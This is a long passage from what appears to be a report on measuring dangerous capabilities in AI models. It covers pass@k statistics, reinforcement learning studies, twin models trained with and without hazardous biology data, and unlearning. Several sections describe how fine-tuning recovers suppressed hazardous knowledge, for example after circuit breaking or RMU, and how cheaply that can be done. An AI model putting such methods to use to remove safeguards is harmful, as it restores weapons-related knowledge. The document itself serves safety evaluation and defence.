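The comparison is cleanest if the two versions share all their training except the safety stage. A helpful-only version made from an older checkpoint may lack skills that the released model learned later, so its score could understate what an attacker could get. Attackers who have the weights can also go beyond avoiding refusals and train the model further on the dangerous task. OpenAI simulated this with its open gpt-oss models before releasing them.

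### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k helps to distinguish an ability that fine-tuning created from one that it made more reliable. If the earlier state fails on the first attempt but usually succeeds within 100, it already had some of the ability. The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but one lucky or unlucky attempt can change the result. Yue and colleagues used a standard formula that makes better use of the data. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes:

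pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The evaluator then averages the result over all tasks.

For example, a model that succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2%. The chance that a random half of the attempts includes neither success is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.25, so pass@50 is about 75%. An evaluator who took 2% as the true success rate and calculated 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ would get only 64%. This shortcut underestimates pass@50 on average, whereas the formula is unbiased, which means its errors average out over repeated evaluations.

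The result for a single task is still very uncertain. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which gives a pass@50 between 11% and 97%. Pass@k becomes informative only when the evaluator averages over many tasks. It is least reliable when k equals the number of attempts, because a single success then moves a task's estimated pass@k from 0% to 100%.

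Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Take a test with 50 easier and 50 harder tasks:

| | Success rate, easier tasks | Success rate, harder tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |

The fine-tuned model is five times as likely to succeed at a random task on the first attempt, but it has almost stopped solving the harder ones.

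### Evidence that reinforcement learning mainly raises reliability

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in April 2025. Many researchers believed that reinforcement learning with rewards from answer-checking software taught models new ways of reasoning. To test this, the team compared models before and after such training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For programming and questions about images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because open projects usually begin reinforcement learning from such models.

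The trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the earlier version had never solved.

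Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others of the same kind:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
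| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% in the base model to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The paper describes this as a rise in pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5%, which is the gain from step 150. Much of the gain after that step was specific to the training problems, where pass@1 rose by 16 points, compared with only 3 on the others. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had been through the training set about 29 times.

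Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern. They studied two small Qwen models trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO makes the model attempt each problem several times, often eight, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a problem it solves 30% of the time, but an 8% chance at one it solves 1% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model can already solve fairly often, and changes that help with those can make rare solutions to harder problems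 even rarer.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. After training, 83% of the test questions that the smaller model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts moved into a higher success-rate band. Of the questions it had solved only one to four times, 17% dropped to no successes.

### Evidence that it can add abilities

Other researchers have found gains that persist over many attempts. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with models that had already learned to reason by training on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They applied reinforcement learning with about 49,000 mathematics problems and then 8,520 programming problems. They tested their 7-billion-parameter model before and after this training on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, sampling 1,024 answers per problem from each version. The trained version was ahead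 by about 10 points at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. With 64 attempts per problem, it also solved 23 problems that the earlier version had never solved.

This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning stage extended what the model could do. The comparison used the checkpoint from just before that stage, which is the right reference state for measuring what the stage added. That checkpoint was not a base model, so the comparison cannot show whether the ability was already present after pre-training.

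Reinforcement learning may add more on long tasks. In *KARL* (2026), the company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search large document collections. Over three rounds of training, one version learned to write reports from biomedical papers. Databricks measured the best score among k attempts, which, unlike pass@k, gives credit for partly correct reports. After training, the better of two attempts scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the original model. But many of the base models that Yue and colleagues studied needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up with their trained versions, and the benchmark has only 65 questions.

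Databricks trained another version to identify a person or thing from clues spread across many documents. The trained version solved, at least once, 37% of the prompts that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, although Databricks had excluded these prompts from training. This figure may overstate what training added, because the original model might also solve some of these prompts in a second set of 16 attempts. Failing 16 times is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%, and even a 5% rate would give a 56% chance of at least one success in the second set. An evaluator should therefore also retest the earlier state and count only the improvement beyond what a second try would produce.

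Most of the trained model's gain on the clue-finding task came from better summaries. During a long search, the model has to summarise its own record to make room for more. The original model scored 0.44 when it did both the searching and the summarising, and the trained model scored 0.57. When the trained model searched and the original summarised, the score was 0.46. With the roles swapped, it was 0.54. A test with short, self-contained questions would barely measure the ability to summarise a long search.

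Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address the fact that a model learns nothing when all its attempts fail. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The totals imply that the models also stopped solving 38 problems they had solved before.

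These gains don't show that reinforcement learning alone can add abilities, since the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas. Weak elicitation may also have lowered the baselines in the evaluation by Cai and colleagues, in which case part of the measured gain could come from learning to work within the evaluation's limits. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 and solved only 16.7% of the problems in 256 attempts. Yet a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged 55.5% on single attempts at the same problems in its developer's own tests, which allowed long answers, according to Chen and colleagues.

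Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning can depend on the training that precedes it. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pre-training. At a very early checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school-level mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. But when they first trained a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the worked solutions, so reinforcement learning mainly refined its existing ability. The reported results exclude some failed runs from the earliest checkpoints, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

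### Recalling facts

Many dangerous tasks depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning helps models recall facts. They trained three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without writing out their reasoning. They then tested the models on other questions, excluding any about facts in the training set, so the models could not have learned the answers during this training.

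On one benchmark, Natural Questions, accuracy rose after training from 21% to 34% for the Qwen model and from 30% to 46% for the Llama model. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as they had before training with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially as the number of attempts increased towards 256. Before training, the models could already produce most of these answers, but only rarely.

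The trained model also answered some questions that an earlier state had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. It got between 6% and 13% of them right when it gave its single most likely answer. Yang and colleagues infer that the models had stored these facts but almost never expressed them. Some of the correct answers might instead be better guesses, but the result shows that a model can fail 128 times and then succeed without learning the fact in between. An evaluator who tested only the earlier state could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

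### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in their reference states and in how many attempts they allowed:

| Study | Reference state | Most attempts per task | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Base models for mathematics, fine-tuned models otherwise | 1,024 | Earlier state usually ahead |
| Chen and colleagues | Model trained on a stronger model's answers | 1,024 | Trained model ahead by about 10 points |
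| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | 16 | Trained model ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned models | 256 | Trained model ahead by 9.8 points, with a teacher's help |
| Bansal and colleagues | Base checkpoints | 32 | Trained model ahead |
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuned models | 256 | Gap much smaller than with few attempts |

Part of the disagreement may come from the limits on attempts. *KARL* allowed at most 16 attempts and Bansal and colleagues at most 32, and the earlier states might have caught up if given more. Low limits can't explain the lead that Chen and colleagues found at 1,024 attempts.

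Task length probably matters too. On long tasks, such as the 32-step cyber attack described earlier, steady gains on each step can look like a sudden new ability, and even 256 attempts may not correct for this. If training raises the chance of completing each step of a 50-step task from 80% to 95%, pass@256 rises from about 0.4% to almost 100%, although training only made existing skills more reliable. For long tasks, evaluators should therefore also test each step separately, starting the model as it was before fine-tuning from the point where that step begins.

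The amount and variety of training also differed. In Yue and colleagues' study, pass@256 fell as training continued, so longer training by itself isn't enough to add abilities. But they trained their model repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems. Chen and colleagues used many more problems, favoured hard ones in the later stages, and trained for over a thousand steps in the first stage alone. A wider range of problems gives a model more chances to find a method it rarely uses and makes it less likely to memorise particular answers.

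Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so 256 attempts explore fewer approaches. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by increasing the randomness of a trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a loss of variety explains only part of the difference. To preserve variety, Chen and colleagues updated the model only once on each batch of fresh answers. In their early experiments with several updates per batch, variety collapsed after about 100 steps.

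Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' success, although these samples are small. Luck also can't explain the disagreement about programming, where an answer has to pass a full set of tests.

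Even when a trained model solves only problems it could solve before training, it may solve them in a new way. Kim and colleagues trained a base model on its own correct answers, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead trained it on correct answers from a version that had undergone reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%. The second set of answers must have contained something useful that was rare or missing in the first. Yue and colleagues found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that the base model already had the methods, but they checked only two problems.

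The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on short problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while broader training, longer tasks or help from a teacher can add to a model's abilities. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish what the same training stage does in a leading developer's model. To find out, the developer has to test the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

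### Giving both states the same task training

An evaluator can reduce weak elicitation by briefly training both states on the type of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developer gave it more practice at the kind of task in the benchmark. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before comparing them.

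To apply this to a base model and its fine-tuned successor, the evaluator sets aside practice tasks that don't overlap with the test, trains a copy of each state on them with the same settings, and tests all four versions. The results might look like this:

| | Without task training | With task training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model | 40% | 44% |

The gap shrinks from 35 points to 6. Most of the original difference probably came from skills that a little training can teach, such as following the format, using the tools and knowing when to stop. If the base model had reached only 8% after the same training, there would be much stronger evidence that the ability was new.

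The drawback is that the 38% baseline measures the base model after task training, and that training may have taught it part of the ability as well as brought it out. Cai and colleagues used only about 20 teacher-written solutions per round, so even a few examples can matter. Kim and colleagues found that learning from a teacher extended a model's capability only when the teacher supplied new knowledge as well as patterns of reasoning. The practice tasks should therefore teach the form of the test without its dangerous content. For a virology test, they could be harmless laboratory problems in the same format. This also avoids making the tested copies more dangerous.

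Too little training can instead leave a real ability hidden. In the experiments on factual recall, fine-tuning the Qwen model on correct answers raised its accuracy on new questions only from 21% to 24%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 34%. An evaluator who used the first method for the task training could have mistaken the remaining gap for new knowledge. It is therefore worth varying the amount and type of training and reporting the scores with and without it. The base model probably had the ability if a few dozen harmless examples close the gap, but the training may have created it if closing the gap takes thousands of detailed examples.

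### Why both measures matter for danger

Pass@1 and pass@k correspond to different kinds of danger. A model with a high pass@k is most useful to an attacker who can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt has worked, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts may be good enough. But someone who asks for a laboratory protocol and gets 50 different answers may have to run the experiments to find out which one is right.

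Suppose an attacker has a checker, which could be a person or another model, that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Chance that a random answer is correct | Chance that an accepted answer is correct | Chance of at least one correct answer in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 16% | 64% |
| 40% | 40% | 86% | Almost 100% |

With the first model, the attacker probably has a correct answer somewhere among the 50, but most of the answers that pass the check are wrong. With the second, the attacker can usually trust an answer that passes. Training that moved a model from the first row to the second would greatly increase the danger, even if the model learned nothing new.

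The work on factual recall shows that the right answer can be hard to pick out without a reliable check. Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the earlier states. The gains were marginal, far smaller than those from reinforcement learning, because the correct answer was often among the 32 but not the most common.

Reliability also matters when success is easy to recognise. Failed attempts take time and money, and in a real cyber attack each one may alert the defenders. Databricks found that its trained search model cost less per question than the original because it needed fewer steps. So a developer should not dismiss a large rise in pass@1 just because pass@256 stayed the same.

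Pass@k for the base model is more useful as an early warning. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. If a base model completes a dangerous task even once in 100 attempts, further training could make the ability reliable, so its developer should prepare safeguards first. A base model that never succeeds is less worrying, but the recovered facts show that even 128 failures don't rule out a hidden ability.

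## Baselines for pre-training: a twin model trained without the data

An evaluator can measure what fine-tuning added by testing the base model, but no equally useful state exists before pre-training. An untrained network has random weights, so it produces meaningless text and scores about 25% on a test with four options per question. Almost any trained model does better, which shows that pre-training taught it something, but not which of the hundreds of millions of documents mattered.

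Comparing a model with an untrained network can exaggerate what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. A model that had learned only this trick, and no biology, would score 21 percentage points higher than an untrained network.

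A more useful reference is a twin model with the same architecture, trained on the same number of tokens and the same data except for the documents in question. The twin can learn the same shortcuts, so the difference in scores mostly reflects the missing documents. If the developer introduced those documents late in training, a checkpoint from just before that point can also serve as the reference. This requires no extra training, but the checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards.

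### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained a set of such twins from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were for an annealing stage, in which a developer restarts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and trains on selected, higher-quality text. Half of this text was new web pages, and the rest was mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn some hazardous knowledge that filtering could prevent, and trained only until that model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio.

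The filters start with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. It removed 8.4% of the web documents in the first stage and 9.4% of the annealing documents, including a lot of harmless biology. A weaker filter passes the flagged documents to a classifier, which restores those it judges safe. This filter removed only 5.0% of the annealing documents. An "extra weak" version, with a more permissive classifier, removed 0.9% in the first stage and 2.0% in annealing.

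The filtered models repeated some of the remaining documents to reach 550 billion tokens. They are therefore imperfect twins of the unfiltered model, differing in this repetition as well as in the missing text.

### The effect on hazardous and general knowledge

The researchers dropped 405 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 for the multiple-choice test. A second test, with 1,076 questions, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without seeing the list of options. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The researchers measured general ability with four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

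| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, all four filtered models score close to chance. With the options shown, the strong filter lowers the score by 7.6 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference, so random variation in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The largest difference among the four filtered models is 2.8 points, which is too small to rank the filters.

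A filtered model might also score lower because the filter removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on the same set of nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing hazardous content. Both models improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed near 10. Missing knowledge therefore explains the gap better than unfamiliarity with the format.

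### Which pair answers which question

The team also released checkpoints from the end of the first 500 billion tokens, both with and without filtering. Together with the finished models, these allow several comparisons:

| Question | Models to compare |
|---|---|
| Did the removed text produce the knowledge? | Finished unfiltered model and finished filtered model |
| How much of the gap existed before annealing? | Unfiltered and filtered checkpoints at 500 billion tokens |
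| Did knowledge grow during annealing? | Unfiltered checkpoint at 500 billion tokens and finished unfiltered model |
| Does a broader annealing filter remove more hazardous knowledge? | Two finished models with the same first filter and different annealing filters |
| How much did the hazardous annealing text add by itself? | No released pair |

Comparing the model before and after annealing can show when a gain occurred but not whether the hazardous text caused it, because the annealing stage also added other science text, practice with instructions and a new learning-rate schedule. To isolate the effect of the hazardous text, an evaluator would need a model trained on unfiltered web text and filtered annealing text, but none of the runs filters only one stage. Someone could create this model by repeating the annealing stage from the unfiltered checkpoint with filtered data, which would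 take 50 billion tokens, one eleventh of a full run.

### Relearning as a check on absence

To test whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge or only failed to express it, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose only safeguards were added after pre-training.

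Fine-tuning on harmless text separates the two explanations more clearly. Circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. When the researchers fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia articles, its hazardous knowledge quickly returned. The articles were not about weapons biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

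This resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards, but small in absolute terms. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens are less than 0.1% of what the models saw in pre-training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a greater obstacle than computing, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

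### What these twins leave open

Comparing the twins measures what a model has stored in its weights, not what it can do with a search engine. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant passage well when the researchers gave it to them, so an attacker with the right documents might get similar help from both twins. The researchers point out that such an attacker could also read the documents without the model, but this is less reassuring if the model can explain or combine them.

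Random variation between training runs is also hard to assess, because the team released only one model for each combination of filters. All four filtered models score below the unfiltered one on both biology tests, so a single unlucky filtered run can't explain the result. But all four are compared with the same unfiltered model, and if that run happened to learn an unusually large amount of biology, all four differences are too large. Some scores on the general tests also appear unstable. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the five models range from 47% to 54%, and the paper gives the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another. With this much variation, a side effect of a few points would be hard to detect.

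The models were also weak for their size by 2025 standards, and the tests cover factual knowledge, not laboratory planning or tool use. A leading model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remained in its training data.

### Anthropic's experiment and later work

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% chance level, and filtering removed 2.9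 of those points, or 33%. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown and essentially all of it when they were hidden.

These percentages can't be used to rank the two filters. Anthropic described its models only as medium-sized, and its test covered more than biology. Its unfiltered model also scored much closer to chance, so there was less knowledge to remove.

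The experiment shows why an evaluator needs the twin model and can't just check the filter. On artificial test documents, a large model prompted to identify hazardous text outperformed the smaller classifier that Anthropic eventually chose. But when Anthropic combined the two in a filter and trained a model on the filtered data, that model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. Chen, Tucker and their co-workers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

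In 2026, researchers extended the method to a range of sizes, though not to language models larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them, and expressed the effect as a slowdown:

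slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The slowdown grew with model size, and for the largest models it reached a factor of about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The models cover only about two orders of magnitude of compute, so the second figure apparently requires extending the unfiltered trend to models much smaller than any in the series, which makes it less precise than it looks. But the largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, which supports the conclusion that they had learned little medicine.

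Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The gap between the two versions on viral proteins widened with each increase in size, while performance on other proteins barely changed. They also removed progressively narrower groups of viruses. At 650 million parameters, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed. Nested filters like these let evaluators trace an ability to a particular part of the data, which they can't do with a single twin.

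They also describe a case with no unfiltered twin. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded genomes, which improved several of its abilities. Without that twin, nobody knows how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

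### Public checkpoint series

Outsiders can rarely train a twin, but they can use published checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. EleutherAI's Pythia series (2023) contains models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each, from the untrained network to the finished model. The order of each model's training data is known. Pythia also includes a second version of each model, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, which can serve as a rough twin for studying repetition. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints, training data and code for its OLMo models.

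Suppose the final Pythia checkpoint can do a task and the first can't. If the model never loses the ability after gaining it, an evaluator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the series that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. About eight tests can locate the change between two adjacent checkpoints in the series of 154. For most of the run, adjacent checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The evaluator can then search the text the model was trained on in that interval.

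When an ability first appears between two checkpoints, the timing alone doesn't show that the data in that interval caused it. The ability may depend on all the model's earlier training data, with the last interval only raising it to a level the test could detect. To establish that particular documents mattered, someone has to restart from the earlier checkpoint and train through the interval without them. The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run, where the rate is still high, usually performs worse than a model whose developer planned to finish there.

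The main limitation for dangerous capabilities is that the public models are weak. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model has the same architecture as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, and it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio only after training on almost twice as many tokens, with a science-heavy final stage. On harder tests, every checkpoint in a series may score zero unless the evaluator tracks a continuous measure, such as the probability each checkpoint assigns to the correct answer.

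### The retrained reference in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of some training data from a finished model. The usual standard of success is a twin retrained from scratch without that data. If A is the training procedure, D the full data, F the data to forget and U the unlearning method, the goal is

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

Training is partly random, so unlearning is defined by comparing the distribution of models it could produce with the distribution that training without the data could produce. In exact unlearning the two distributions are identical, and in approximate unlearning they are hard to tell apart. In practice, researchers usually compare a few test scores from a few models, which is a much weaker check.

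Matching the twin is different from getting the lowest possible score. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the subject to be forgotten. The model then predicted medical text much worse than the filtered twins, so on that measure it seemed to know less. But at 1.8 billion parameters, it caught up with the unfiltered model with one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as the twin trained with token removal. A model that had never learned the material would not have recovered so fast, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

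A twin trained without the data can still be dangerous if the remaining data contain enough related information, so a developer may want to do more than filter. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting it to predict medical text worse. To match the unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, it needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained on filtered text without this adjustment. Comparing the two shows how much of the resistance to fine-tuning came from filtering alone.

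### The cost of a second training run

One objection is that training a frontier model twice is too expensive. Each *Deep Ignorance* run took about 15,600 chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $63,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. At the same rate, a 60-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 144 million chip-hours and cost about $580 million. The developer would also need a separate twin for each kind of data it wanted to study.

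Time is another obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers may not discover that their filtering has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is slow and expensive. She thought private companies "could absolutely do this", but said they reveal little about their pre-training. Her remark was about filtering experiments in general and doesn't show that a company could afford to train a second copy of its largest model.

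Small twins avoid most of the expense. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

so a pair of models with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens costs 2% as much as one full run. The evidence that small twins reveal the direction of an effect is fairly good, since filtering reduced the targeted knowledge in text models of several sizes and in protein models. They are less useful for abilities that small models lack. Rathi and Radford could give their medical exams only to their largest models, because the smaller ones were too weak even without filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found no significant effect on predicting the consequences of mutations in viral proteins at 150 million parameters or below, but a clear one at 650 million and 3 billion. Anyone who had stopped at the small twins would have concluded that the viral data didn't matter for this ability.

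A developer can compare full-size models by saving a checkpoint late in training, before introducing the data, then training one copy with the data and one without. In *Deep Ignorance*, repeating the annealing stage for a second copy would add only 9% to the number of training tokens. But if the hazardous text is spread throughout pre-training, both copies will already have learned from it. The developer can avoid this by filtering that text out of the main run and adding it to one copy's training at the end.

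The protein experiments provide the best support for this approach. After Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on the missing viral sequences, it matched the unfiltered twin on their main measures, but not on every test. Reaching that level took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half a percent of the compute that the formula above gives for pre-training. The recovered model also responded to further fine-tuning almost exactly as the unfiltered twin did. In that domain, adding the data late was a close substitute for including it from the start. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of language models could also restore removed content without retraining from scratch, but there is much less evidence for large models.

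Extrapolation uses twins of several sizes to predict the gap at full scale, just as developers predict a new model's score from earlier ones. There is reasonable support for the trend that filtering works better in larger models. Besides the text and protein results above, Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues that found this trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The size of the effect at frontier scale is much more uncertain. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters for quality rather than danger, finds that using no filter can be best for a language model, so a choice that works at small scale may not work at larger scale.

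The two studies also differ on how model size affects relearning. The data needed to restore the missing ability, measured as a share of pre-training tokens, fell with size in Rathi and Radford's text models and rose in the protein models. Part of this difference may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. A developer that extrapolates from small twins should therefore scale the twins' training data with model size in the same way it will for the full model, and should test the prediction on a late branch of the full model before relying on it.

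## Attributing a change to one intervention

A twin model trained without certain data is one case of a more general method. An intervention is any identifiable change in how a developer makes or runs a model, such as added data, a fine-tuning stage or a new tool. Its effect is the difference between the model with the intervention and the same model without it, all else equal:

effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

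A model either went through the intervention or it didn't, so an evaluator can observe its score on a fixed test in only one of those conditions. The evaluator has to estimate the other score, the counterfactual, from a second model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines memorisation as a model's ability to predict a text after training on it minus the ability it would have had without training on it.

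The evaluator has to specify what "all else equal" means before running the comparison. Suppose a developer wants to know the effect of training a model on 10 billion tokens of cyber data. The comparison model could train on 10 billion fewer tokens in total, or it could train on 10 billion tokens of other text in place of the cyber data. The first comparison measures the effect of adding the cyber data, and the second measures the effect of using it instead of the other text.

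An intervention's effect can refer to one particular model or to a training method. Lesci and colleagues point out that researchers who average results across many models trained with and without a text learn about the architecture, not about any specific model.

### Why comparing two releases is not enough

Suppose a developer's spring model solves 20% of a set of cyber tasks and its autumn model solves 44%. In between, the developer added reports on software vulnerabilities to the training data, lengthened reinforcement learning, built a better command-line tool and spent more time on prompts. The 24-point difference combines the effects of all four changes, plus chance. The evaluator can remove part of it by running the spring model with the new tool and prompts, as in the two-by-two comparison of harnesses. If the spring model then scores 29%, 15 points remain. These come from the data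 and the reinforcement learning, and further testing of these two models cannot separate the two effects, because neither model has one change without the other.

Comparing many models doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of one intervention. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) distinguishes selecting datasets that happen to have a property from intervening to give datasets that property. Developers that train on a lot of cyber data probably also care more about cyber tasks and build better tools for them, so their models would tend to score higher even if the data had no effect.

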